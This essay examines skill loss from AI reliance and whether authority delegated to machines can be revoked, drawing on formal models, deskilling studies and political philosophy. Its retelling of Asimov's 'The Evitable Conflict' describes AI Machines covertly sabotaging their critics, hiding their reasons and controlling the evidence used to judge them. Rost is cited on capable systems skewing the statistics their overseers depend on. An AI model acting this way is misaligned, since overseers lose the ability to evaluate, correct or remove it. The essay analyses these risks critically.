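The first faults are small. A lecturer called Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the problem shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that she can reach it only through the committee she is complaining about. Nobody repairs the music, and in time she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. Once people stop complaining, nothing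 draws attention to the failure of the repair system.

However, they cannot get used to going without sleep, and they protest when their beds fail to appear. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus has itself broken down. Nobody suggests teaching people how the Machine works until this point, when officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is in France. Communications fail, then light and air, and crowds die in the tunnels, some shouting for respirators. The loss is strictly irreversible for them but not for humanity, because other people have survived on the surface.

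The least realistic part of Forster's story is that obvious faults go unrepaired for so long. A real agency could call in another supplier or foreign engineers, whereas the story has a single Machine for the whole world. But faults in real systems can be much harder to notice than the bad music in the story, as Australia's unlawful payment cancellations were.

*The Feeling of Power* (Asimov, 1958) imagines a society that regains a lost skill. On a future Earth at war with the planet Deneb, everyone relies on pocket computers and nobody can do arithmetic without them. Computers have long designed other computers, so people no longer know how they work. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby. He teaches himself to multiply on paper by imitating them, and shows a disbelieving general and a congressman that 17 times 23 is 391. The congressman learns the method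 in a week, and a senior programmer is soon doing long division.

Aub has several advantages. The old machines were simple enough for a hobbyist to understand, arithmetic follows explicit rules, and the modern computers still work, so he can check every answer he gets. Forster's characters, by contrast, try to learn only when their Machine is already failing. A benefits office that trained staff while its software was running could compare their decisions with the software's and investigate the differences. If it waited for a breakdown, it could not make that comparison.

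Asimov does not suggest that people regain control when they regain a skill. The same leaders are in charge before and after people relearn the skill. The general wants to put human pilots in missiles because he considers people more dispensable than computers, and Aub kills himself when he learns of the plan.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why people tend to do badly at the work that automation leaves them. In most automated systems, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who typically watches the system and takes over when it fails. Operators lose their skill at the automated tasks because they no longer use it. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than the old routine did.

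Watching an automated system does little to prepare people to run it. People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and someone who has not been controlling a process needs time to work out what state it is in. The problem grows as the automation becomes more reliable. Operators stay in practice if a system fails every week, but one that fails every five years may need the most expensive training, and its managers have the least reason to pay for it. Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

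Her argument only partly applies to a benefits office. In New Zealand, staff still handle the more complicated claims, so those who remain get plenty of practice at difficult decisions. But the office has fewer people who can decide claims, and new staff no longer get the easy cases they used to learn on.

The best-known evidence comes from airline pilots. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites simulator research in which pilots' manual control held up well, but 38 to 44 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that manual control suffers too. In that study, 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total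 experience did. Because the study compared different pilots with each other, it could not show anyone losing a skill, but the importance of recent practice is what Bainbridge would have expected.

### Why leaving is harder than joining

If skills fade without practice, people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to do the work without it. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) mathematically derives the consequences for a population of workers.

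Each worker in the model does the same task, either alone or with AI. Working alone earns the worker's own skill, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. Working with AI earns a benefit, *b*, which is the same for everyone. For illustration, Lambiotte supposes that workers reconsider their choice about once a week. With the paper's standard settings, skill then changes at these weekly rates:

- working alone, *s* rises at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − *s*)
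- working with AI, *s* falls at a rate of 0.2 × *s*

When reconsidering, a worker looks at one randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, the worker copies the colleague with probability

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

Workers see what a colleague earns but do not consider what they themselves would earn if they switched to the colleague's way of working. An AI user may therefore copy a highly skilled colleague and then find that they have lost the skill to do the same.

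Suppose *b* is 0.6. In an office where everyone is an expert with a skill of 1, a worker who tries AI earns 0.6 while the others earn 1, so AI use does not spread. It would spread there only if *b* were greater than 1.

In an office where everyone has used AI for so long that nobody has any skill left, AI is still worth only 0.6, and the staff would all earn more if they became experts again. But a worker who gives up AI starts by earning nothing, and needs about four and a half weeks of practice to get back to 0.6. At first, each time this worker reconsiders, there is a 74 per cent chance of going back to AI. Under the model's equations, the worker has only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting that long. The attempt dies out because someone who gives up AI wins over, on average, fewer than one colleague (0.57) before returning to it.

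The attempt spreads only if the average skill of these workers, over the time that they hold out, is higher than *b*, which with these settings requires *b* to be below 0.32. An office of experts therefore adopts AI only if AI is worth more than 1, while an office without skills abandons it only if it is worth less than 0.32. At any value in between, an office stays as it is. This is hysteresis, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies, but Arthur's adopters stay because so many others have made the same choice, whereas these workers stay because they have lost their own skills. They lose more the longer they use AI.

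A temporary advantage can therefore have lasting effects. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 workers who occasionally switched at random, and temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a supplier might do by cutting its prices. The workers always went back to working mostly without AI when the increase lasted 15 weeks, but never did within the simulated period when it lasted 17 weeks, even though *b* had returned to 0.6.

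#### Who holds the remaining skill

An office's average skill does not determine which way it will go. If *x* is the share of workers who use AI, and *m* is the average skill of those who work without it, then *x* changes each week at a rate of

0.8 × *x* × (1 − *x*) × (*b* − *m*)

The skill of AI users does not appear in this equation, because their colleagues never see them use it.

Two hypothetical large agencies, North and South, each have a *b* of 0.6. In both, 70% of staff use AI, and 60% of all staff are experts with a skill of 1. The other 40% have no skill.

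| Per 100 staff | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Experts working without AI | 27 | 9 |
| Experts using AI | 33 | 51 |
| Average skill of those working without AI | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Initial weekly change in AI users | −5 | +5 |
| Eventual outcome | nobody uses AI | everybody uses AI |

The first week's movement does not always decide the outcome, because experts who return from AI bring some skill back with them. Lambiotte ran simulations to find what share of the people working without AI must be experts for an agency to return to independent work. With North's mix of AI users, the threshold is about 75 per cent, and North has 90 per cent. South's threshold is about 55 per cent, because it has more experts among its AI users, but it has only 30 per cent. Overall, skill affects the outcome about three times as much when it belongs to someone working without AI as when it belongs to an AI user.

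The people working without AI include some who recently stopped using it and are still relearning, which lowers the group's average skill. People who never adopted AI have had the most practice, so an agency's chance of returning to work without AI depends heavily on them. North and South would score the same on a survey that measured only average competence.

Whether people can return at all also depends more on how fast they relearn than on how fast they forget. If they relearn twice as fast, AI users start to return once *b* falls below 0.49, instead of 0.32. If they forget faster, that threshold doesn't change, but a shorter period of cheap AI is enough to trap them.

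Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, and the weekly timescale is only an illustration, since few people become expert caseworkers in three months. The model also leaves out managers. If a ministry ordered all its staff to stop using AI, nobody could go back to using it, and under the same equations their skill would rise from 0 to 0.9 in less than 12 weeks. The lock-in arises because each worker decides separately and bears the burden of relearning alone. An order would avoid that problem, though the ministry would have to accept poor work while the staff relearned. Where AI already does better work than experts, *b* is above 1 and the simple version of the model leads to full adoption, so the staff would have no reason to take the work back unless the AI got worse, became expensive or became unavailable.

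### The enrichment paradox

In Lambiotte's model, people who have lost all their skill relearn as fast as they ever could. Park and colleagues assume instead that people need some skill to gain more, as a student needs algebra to learn calculus. Their model follows human skill, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*, both between 0 and 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

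The part before the minus sign is learning, which speeds up with existing skill and with practice (1 − *D*). Because of the small number ε, normally 0.01, people with no skill can still learn a little. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which increases with delegation. People delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate.

In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as AI capability, *K*, was below 0.80. Average skill was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. They call this loss of human skill as AI improves the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

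Chance events in the simulation lower the threshold. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population remains stable until *K* reaches 1, but in the simulation random variation pushes some people into dependence earlier, and others follow. Lambiotte's adoption threshold similarly drops from 1 to 0.82 when 2 per cent of workers' decisions are random experiments. Both models suggest that AI can displace human skill somewhat before the AI matches an expert.

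In Lambiotte's model, workers eventually abandon AI if it becomes poor enough, but in the model by Park and colleagues, a population that delegates everything stays dependent however poor the AI becomes. Park and colleagues also argue that taking the AI away would hardly help, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

The paper's own equation does not support that claim. With the AI removed and the paper's standard values, people starting from zero regain half of full skill in about 92 units of time. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units, apparently because it applies the very slow initial rate of learning to the whole recovery. Elsewhere the paper reports 77.8, which matches recovery from a skill of 0.01. If one unit is a month, ten years of complete delegation would reduce skill from 1 to about 0.03, and recovering to 0.5 would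 take between five and six years. That is far less than centuries, but still much too long for a country whose benefit system had just failed.

Park and colleagues are more careful about the threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis until long-term studies test the model's structural predictions. They write that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not those predictions, which are the critical threshold and the two stable states. Even the rates are weakly supported, because the researchers estimated them from a single measurement in each of four fields. For aviation, they treated a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent loss of skill over 20 years, although a pilot who fails a test may have lost a little skill or a lot. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries well when internet access is used as a proxy for delegation. But those scores changed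 gradually, so they cannot show whether a sudden collapse is possible.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most discussed field study of skill loss from AI comes from Poland. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres there introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error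 from 1.6 to 10.5.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas than women. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period. They could not rule out a seasonal effect or some other change at the centres. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. It also notes that two other measures did not fall significantly, which it describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

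That last objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth was similar to the drop in the main measure, though it was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but the doctors found only about 90 of them, too few to reveal a moderate decline. Replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

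The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study could not show what happens when doctors lose it permanently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

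| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Individually, six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss might have disappeared some time after they stopped using AI.

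This is encouraging, but it does not show recovery. For that, researchers would have to measure the same doctors' unaided work before they get AI, while they are using it, and after it is removed. The Polish team measured it before and during, and the Norwegian team before and after, so neither saw the same doctors lose a skill and regain it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The result for this group is too imprecise to rule out a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after AI was removed.

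In several randomised experiments, people did worse without AI soon after using it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave some of their 1,222 participants AI help with mathematics or reading for 10 to 15 minutes. When the help stopped, these people solved fewer problems and gave up sooner than those who had never had it. *Borrowed or kept?* tested people's reasoning without AI 20 minutes after a writing task. Those who had followed instructions to adopt AI's text reasoned worse than people who had never used AI, but those who had to work out their own position before consulting it did not.

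Random assignment makes it much clearer that AI use caused these differences. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. Someone who has just had an easy fifteen minutes may be less willing to try hard, which is different from a doctor forgetting how to recognise a polyp.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which compares the decisions people make after an algorithm is removed with those they would have made if they had never used it. Estimating this requires a comparison group that works without the algorithm for the whole period, because people's skills change over time anyway. Neither colonoscopy study had such a group. The evidence so far makes some loss of skill plausible but does not suggest that the loss is permanent.

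### Retraining, and skills that nobody needs again

People who have lost a skill may be able to regain it by practising. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, calls this the most straightforward remedy in principle. The Norwegian results are consistent with this, as is the common experience that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

Retraining works less well for people who never had the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability, from never-skilling, where people fail to develop it because AI does the work they would have learned from. These people need full training, and someone has to give it. Suppose a benefits office needs 170 caseworkers, and each skilled one can train four others every six months. With ten skilled people left, the office has 50 after six months and 250 after a year.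 With only two left, it needs 18 months, so losing eight of the ten delays it by just six months. If it loses all ten, it has to work the job out from documents, as Aub did from old machines, or hire people who have done similar work elsewhere. Like the learner Park and colleagues describe, an office needs some skill to develop more.

Another reply is that many lost skills, such as shoeing a horse, do not matter because few people need them. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating their skills. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors can give more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding which growths are dangerous. They compare this shift to those that followed calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend that doctors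 regularly work with the AI switched off.

This is a good argument as long as people have other work to move into. Park and colleagues tested it by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only one of the two tasks, people who spent the time they saved on the other became slightly more capable overall. When AI could do both, people lost both skills.

Whether anyone will need a skill again also depends on what might go wrong. A shop assistant whose calculator breaks can borrow another, so it hardly matters if they have forgotten long division. Similarly, if the only likely trouble with automated benefit decisions is a bad supplier, the office can replace the software. But officials will need to know how to judge claims themselves if the software fails everywhere at once, or if voters decide that people should do the judging. In Forster's story, almost nobody needed a respirator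 until the Machine failed, and then everyone did. A government can reasonably let a skill disappear if it is confident that neither such a failure nor such a vote will happen, but it should then stop assuring the public that people could always take the work back.

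## Whether authority given to a machine can be withdrawn

A country could keep enough trained caseworkers to decide every benefit claim and still be unable to use them if nobody has the authority to take the work away from the machine. Philosophers argued about this problem long before computers, since people who give power to a king or an assembly may also want it back. They disagreed about whether a people can give up power for good and who should judge that a ruler has failed.

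### Hobbes on authorising a ruler

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English Civil War, makes perhaps the strongest case that subjects may not take power back. Its eighteenth chapter, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Everyone agrees with everyone else to accept as their own all the actions of a sovereign, which is whichever person or assembly the majority chooses. This includes those who voted against the choice.
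2. Each subject is therefore the author of whatever the sovereign does. Subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of wronging them, because nobody can wrong themselves.
3. If subjects changed the form of government without the sovereign's permission, they would break their promises to one another and take back something they had given away.
4. The sovereign cannot forfeit power by breaking the agreement, because the subjects made it among themselves and the sovereign promised nothing.

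Hobbes had a practical reason for arguing that subjects could not take back the authority they had given a king. Suppose the king had accepted power on conditions, and his subjects disagreed about whether he had broken them. With no judge above both sides, they would have to fight it out, which is what they had set up a government to avoid.

Three chapters later, in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect people, because no agreement can remove their right to protect themselves when nobody else can. Subjects may also refuse some orders, such as a command to kill themselves, and a soldier may decline to fight if he finds an adequate substitute.

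Critics have complained since Hobbes's lifetime that these chapters contradict each other. In *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, Odzuck (2024) argues that the chapters are consistent and that Hobbes was partly addressing rulers. On this reading, he reminded them that sovereignty can die to give them a reason to use their absolute power with restraint.

By the argument in chapter 18 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, it would be unjust to switch off a sovereign machine, even if it had harmed people and most of them wanted it gone. But the argument depends on subjects having authorised everything the ruler does, and governments do not delegate to software on those terms. New Zealand's parliament lets a system suspend benefit payments in certain cases, and has not agreed to accept whatever else the system might do. Hobbes allowed for limited authority of this kind in the chapter "Of Persons, Authors,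 and Things Personated", where he writes that people who limit what a representative may do have authorised only the actions within those limits. Today's benefits software also looks much more like the bridges and hospitals he discusses there than like his sovereign. He writes that a bridge or a hospital can have an overseer who acts on its behalf, but that the overseer's authority has to come from the people who own or govern it, since an inanimate thing can't authorise anyone.

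Hobbes thought a ruler could lose control by giving powers away one at a time. A sovereign who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will enforce their judgments. Hobbes considered such a gift void unless the sovereign openly gave up sovereignty too, so a ruler who remains sovereign has a legal right to reclaim the army. That right is of little use if whoever commands the army refuses to hand it over. A parliament that let a machine run its police and collect its taxes could likewise keep its legal supremacy but be unable to take those powers back.

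The rule that obedience ends when protection ends seems to allow withdrawal more readily, but it releases people only once the machine has failed, when they may have lost the skills to do its work. Odzuck's reading raises a further problem, because a reminder of mortality restrains only a ruler who minds losing power. It might restrain the officials and suppliers behind a system, but a formula for allocating home care can't mind losing power.

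### Trust, will and slavery

John Locke argues in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that legislators hold power on trust, for a purpose, and forfeit it if they act against that purpose. The people judge whether this has happened, just as anyone who appoints a deputy can judge the deputy's work. Locke answers the objection that this would cause constant rebellion by saying that people are slow to leave the forms of government they know. They put up with bad laws and official mistakes, and rebel only when a long series of abuses has made the rulers' intentions clear.

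That answers the worry about disorder, but people who are so slow to act may act too late. Locke calls it "rather Mockery than Relief" to tell people that they may set up a new legislature after they have lost the old one, and he concludes that they must also have a right to prevent tyranny before it is complete. He also argues that a traveller may kill a robber who threatens his life, because no court could restore it, but may not attack a man who merely refuses to return £100, because a court could make him pay. By the same reasoning, a government has more cause to stop an automated decision in advance if the decision might lead to an eviction than if the government can simply repay any money lost.

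Locke treats government as a trust, but he argues that a people who permanently give power to an assembly and its successors cannot take it back while that government lasts unless the rulers forfeit it by misconduct. If the people set a time limit, power returns to them when the limit expires. On these terms, anyone who wanted to remove a machine with a permanent mandate would have to show that it had acted against the purpose it was given power to serve, possibly using records that only the machine kept. If the mandate lasted ten years, they could wait and vote against renewal.

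In the chapter "That Sovereignty Is Inalienable" of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a people can hand over its power but not its will. It may want what its ruler wants today, but it cannot promise to want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future. A ruler's commands can still pass for the will of the people if the people are free to oppose them and do not.

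This applies to proposals for machines that would govern by predicting what citizens want. However accurate the predictions were this year, citizens could not promise to agree with next year's. Nobody noticed for more than a year that Australian software was unlawfully cancelling job seekers' payments. Under Rousseau's condition, that silence was not consent, because people cannot oppose an error they don't know about.

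Rousseau's argument may show that a people cannot validly promise away its future will, but a people could still build a system that it later wants to change and cannot. Ignoring the invalid promise would not be enough, because the people would still have to dismantle the working system.

John Stuart Mill considered the individual case in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that the law should not enforce a contract to become a slave because freedom does not include the freedom to give up being free. Society respects people's choices about their own lives partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that they find the result at least bearable. People who sell themselves into slavery give up all later choices, so the fact that they remain slaves is not evidence of what they want.

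A society that gave up all power to change its government would be in a similar position, and many of its members, including everyone born later, would never have agreed to it. But Mill accepts that life continually requires people to agree to particular limits on their freedom, so his argument doesn't rule out automating benefit reviews. He thinks almost every agreement, except those about money, should leave some way out. People who have encouraged others to build their plans on a promise still owe them something, even if the law lets them break it. Likewise, a government would have duties to families who had planned around a payment system, and those duties would affect how and when it should withdraw the system.

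### Binding the next generation, and binding oneself

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy what it produces without damaging it for the next holder. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and proposed that every law and constitution expire after that time.

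The obvious reply is that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. Jefferson answered that repeal is no substitute for expiry, because factions take over assemblies, representation is unequal, and every proposal for change meets obstacles. Suppose that three bodies have to approve a decision, that each has an even chance of doing so, and that their choices are independent. A proposal to repeal an automated system's mandate would succeed one time in eight. If the mandate expired instead, a proposal to renew it would succeed one time in eight, so the mandate would end seven times in eight. Opinion is the same in both cases, and only the default differs. (In practice the bodies would often agree with each other, which would make the gap smaller.)

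Madison disagreed. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his reply that people who enjoy what earlier generations built owe a debt, which they can discharge only by carrying out those generations' wishes. He also feared that a government might lapse before anyone had agreed on the next one. This second objection is serious for an automated pension system. If the system's authority expired while parliament was still arguing, nobody would have the power to pay pensions. An expiry date therefore changes the default only when an alternative is ready to use. Without one, ministers would renew almost any system to keep pensions paid, much as British ministers extended Palantir's health data contract while they prepared to look for a successor.

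Madison's reply is a stronger objection to Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after nineteen years than to his idea that each generation holds the earth in usufruct, with a right to use it but not to use it up. A generation that automates its public offices and lets the skills for running them die out may leave its successors legally free to run them differently, but it has used up part of what they would need to do so.

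The political theorist Jon Elster made the best-known case for binding oneself in advance. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew bind him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Elster describes binding oneself as making one decision now so that one is more likely to carry out another later. A legislature that expects to panic in a war might require more than a simple majority to restrict free speech. Similarly, ministers who know they will be tempted to spend road money on marginal constituencies before an election might leave the allocation to a formula that they cannot adjust. On this view, a government might automate a decision precisely to make it hard to reverse.

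Elster later doubted that constitutions work like this. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write them are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or successors. He also questioned whether a constitution can bind a society at all, because nothing outside the society enforces it. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that Ulysses knew the song would destroy his judgment, whereas citizens who come to reject a constitutional rule may have thought about it more carefully.

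Australia's home care algorithm illustrates Elster's doubt about who is bound, because the government stopped assessors from overriding the results but remained free to change the rules itself. A constitution enforced by AI might overcome the doubt about whether constitutions can bind at all, which would make Waldron's objection more pressing. Advocates of permanent rules tend to leave out that Ulysses also had his crew's ears filled with wax as a precaution. They could not hear the song, so they could untie him once the ship had passed the island.

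### States and corporations as earlier machines

In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that people have already given much of their freedom to two kinds of artificial agent, states and corporations. He takes the comparison from Hobbes, who described the state as an automaton, a man-made object that moves mechanically. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), a review of the book, Runciman thinks these agents have personalities but no consciousness. People designed them to be predictable, and the politicians and executives who appear to run them have less freedom than they imagine. This arrangement has made societies much richer over several centuries, though with regular disasters such as banking crises. Runciman thinks people can no longer choose to live without artificial agents, so they should ask which ones give them the best chance of remaining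 human.

If governing machines are comparable to states and corporations, then people have been trying to withdraw authority from artificial agents for a long time. They have often replaced one agent with another. In 1858, Britain's parliament transferred the government of India from the East India Company to the British state, and the company ceased to exist in 1874. But no modern society has given up states or corporations altogether. This gives some support to Runciman's view that once a society depends on such agents, it will keep choosing between them.

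The main weakness in the analogy is that states and corporations have always needed people to act for them, and those people could refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Senior civil servants refused to carry out its orders, the central bank refused to give it money, and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within days. Weber expected officials to keep working for whoever took control, but these officials did not. Hobbes's sovereign faces the same danger. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes distinguishes between permitting the sovereign to kill someone and agreeing to do the killing oneself. Subjects have only given permission, so a ruler always has to find people who are willing to act.

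A machine that carried out its own orders would not need to find people willing to do it. How much this matters depends on how often people refuse, which is probably not very often. The Post Office found enough investigators and lawyers to pursue subpostmasters for fifteen years. Automated systems also still depend on engineers, suppliers and electricity, so somebody could stop them. But they depend on fewer people, who are further from the results. A caseworker who cuts off a family's income has met the family or at least read its file, while an engineer who maintains the software may never learn that the family exists.

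Outsiders can also influence an organisation through the people inside it, because those people can be punished or replaced. A court can imprison a corporation's directors, and a legislature can replace the head of a central bank. The corporation itself is harder to threaten. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century lawyer and politician, remarked that corporations do as they like because they have neither bodies to kick nor souls to damn. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the official is a machine. A government can install a different model, but the threat of doing so may not change how the current one behaves.

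### Good results and proper authority

Lazar, the philosopher who described automatic authorities, thinks these concerns matter even if the machine governs well. When some people exercise power over others, he argues, they interfere with the others' freedom, place them in an unequal relationship and reduce their share in shaping the society they live in. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. A full answer requires that power serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and belong to the right people. The procedures include giving reasons, treating like cases alike and letting people challenge a decision.

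Lazar's example is the design of contact-tracing apps during the Covid-19 pandemic. A central database might have helped health officials trace infections, with some loss of privacy. Google and Apple, whose software ran the phones, chose a decentralised design that could not feed into manual contact tracing, and apps had to use their system to work well. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance, but he objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. Those authorities kept their legal powers but had no practical way to carry out a different decision.

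Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that algorithms can properly govern when their ends, procedures and authority are all justified, and does not want to abolish their power to do so.

The strongest reply is that results should count for more than this allows. Suppose that officials decide 95 per cent of benefit claims correctly and a machine decides 99 per cent correctly. In a year with a million claims, insisting on officials would mean 40,000 more wrong decisions, and it is fair to ask what those claimants gain from having the right people decide. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports this reply. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. They need to be able to judge its record, but not to understand how it reaches its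 conclusions. Many people accept the decisions of central banks on roughly this basis.

Rost calls the argument from outcomes the strongest case for government by AI, but it requires an independent way to tell whether the outcomes are good. In the case of a central bank, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the central bankers and appoint new ones. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. Rost argues that when a system is far more capable than its overseers, the checks weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the system does. Such a system could also influence the statistics people use to judge it.

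This difficulty affects some of today's systems more than others. Australia's home care algorithm follows written rules, and experienced assessors could compare its results with their own judgments, so Raz's test is usable there and may well favour the machine. But the test supports obedience only while the machine's record stays good, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to notice when the record turns bad and a way to stop obeying. Lazar and his critics disagree about whether an unauthorised machine with excellent results is legitimate, but both positions give a government reason to make sure it can still withdraw the machine's authority.

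### Asimov's Machines and Banks's Culture

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), a government has kept its legal power over machines but cannot tell when to use it. In 2052, four computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one for each region. Small problems have appeared, such as overproduction at a steel company and delays on a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group, are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to suppress the group.

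The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They have therefore arranged minor setbacks that make their opponents lose positions of influence. They do not explain this, because the knowledge would hurt people's pride. They also allow for disobedience when they calculate their next instructions, so ignoring them achieves little.

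Formally, the Machines only give advice, which is the lowest degree of delegation, and Byerley's government could stop taking it. But Byerley has no evidence for deciding whether it should. The Machines produce the figures he would use to judge them, and every region has a Machine, so he has nothing to compare the results with. Calvin's explanation rests on her confidence in how engineers built the Machines. If the Machines had begun to serve a worse purpose, Byerley would at first have seen much the same things, including general prosperity and bad luck for their critics. Locke made the people the judge of whether rulers had kept their trust, but the people in this story lack the evidence to judge the Machines.

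Calvin consoles Byerley with the thought that humanity never controlled its future, because economic and social forces it did not understand always shaped it. This is less comforting than it sounds, because a drought can ruin farmers but can't single out those who campaign for irrigation, as an agent could. The republican theory of freedom, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, also distinguishes agents from impersonal forces. It holds that people are unfree when some agent has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that agent is kind and never interferes.

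Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), offer a more attractive picture. The Culture is a rich society spread across many worlds and ships, where machines called Minds, vastly more intelligent than people, run nearly everything. People can leave the Culture, and a Peace Faction breaks away when most of the Culture votes for war with a religious empire. In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a man called Linter decides to stay on Earth in the 1970s and asks his ship to remove the biological improvements the Culture gave him. The ship does so, and robbers later kill him in New York.

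The freedom to leave answers some of the older objections. In Mill's terms, staying is a choice, so it is some evidence that life there suits the people who stay. Rousseau could count their silence as consent. But leaving takes no authority away from the Minds, who govern everyone else as before after Linter leaves. The humans who remain are mostly passengers on ships they could not run. Leaving also depends on help from the Minds, who could presumably refuse it, so Pettit would still call them masters, though good ones.

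The Culture can be generous because it has almost unlimited wealth and space. A claimant who objects to an automated benefits office can't take a share of the budget and start a different office. For most public decisions, people who want to escape a machine's authority have to persuade their fellow citizens to end it for everybody.

### Formal and effective revocability

Authority is formally revocable if someone has the legal right to end it. It is effectively revocable if they could also find out that they should end it, get their order carried out, and have the work done another way before the delay caused serious harm. Byerley's authority over the Machines is only formal. Kapp's opponents in Berlin had effective power without much formal power, since a strike can bring down a government that the strikers have no legal right to dismiss. Automation tends to weaken effective power by reducing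 the number of people whose refusal would matter.

The Roman republic had a well-tested way to lend great power and get it back. In an emergency it appointed a dictator for no more than six months, to preserve the constitution, not change it. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The time limit helped, but a dictator also lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Once those conditions were gone, Julius Caesar was able to become dictator for life.

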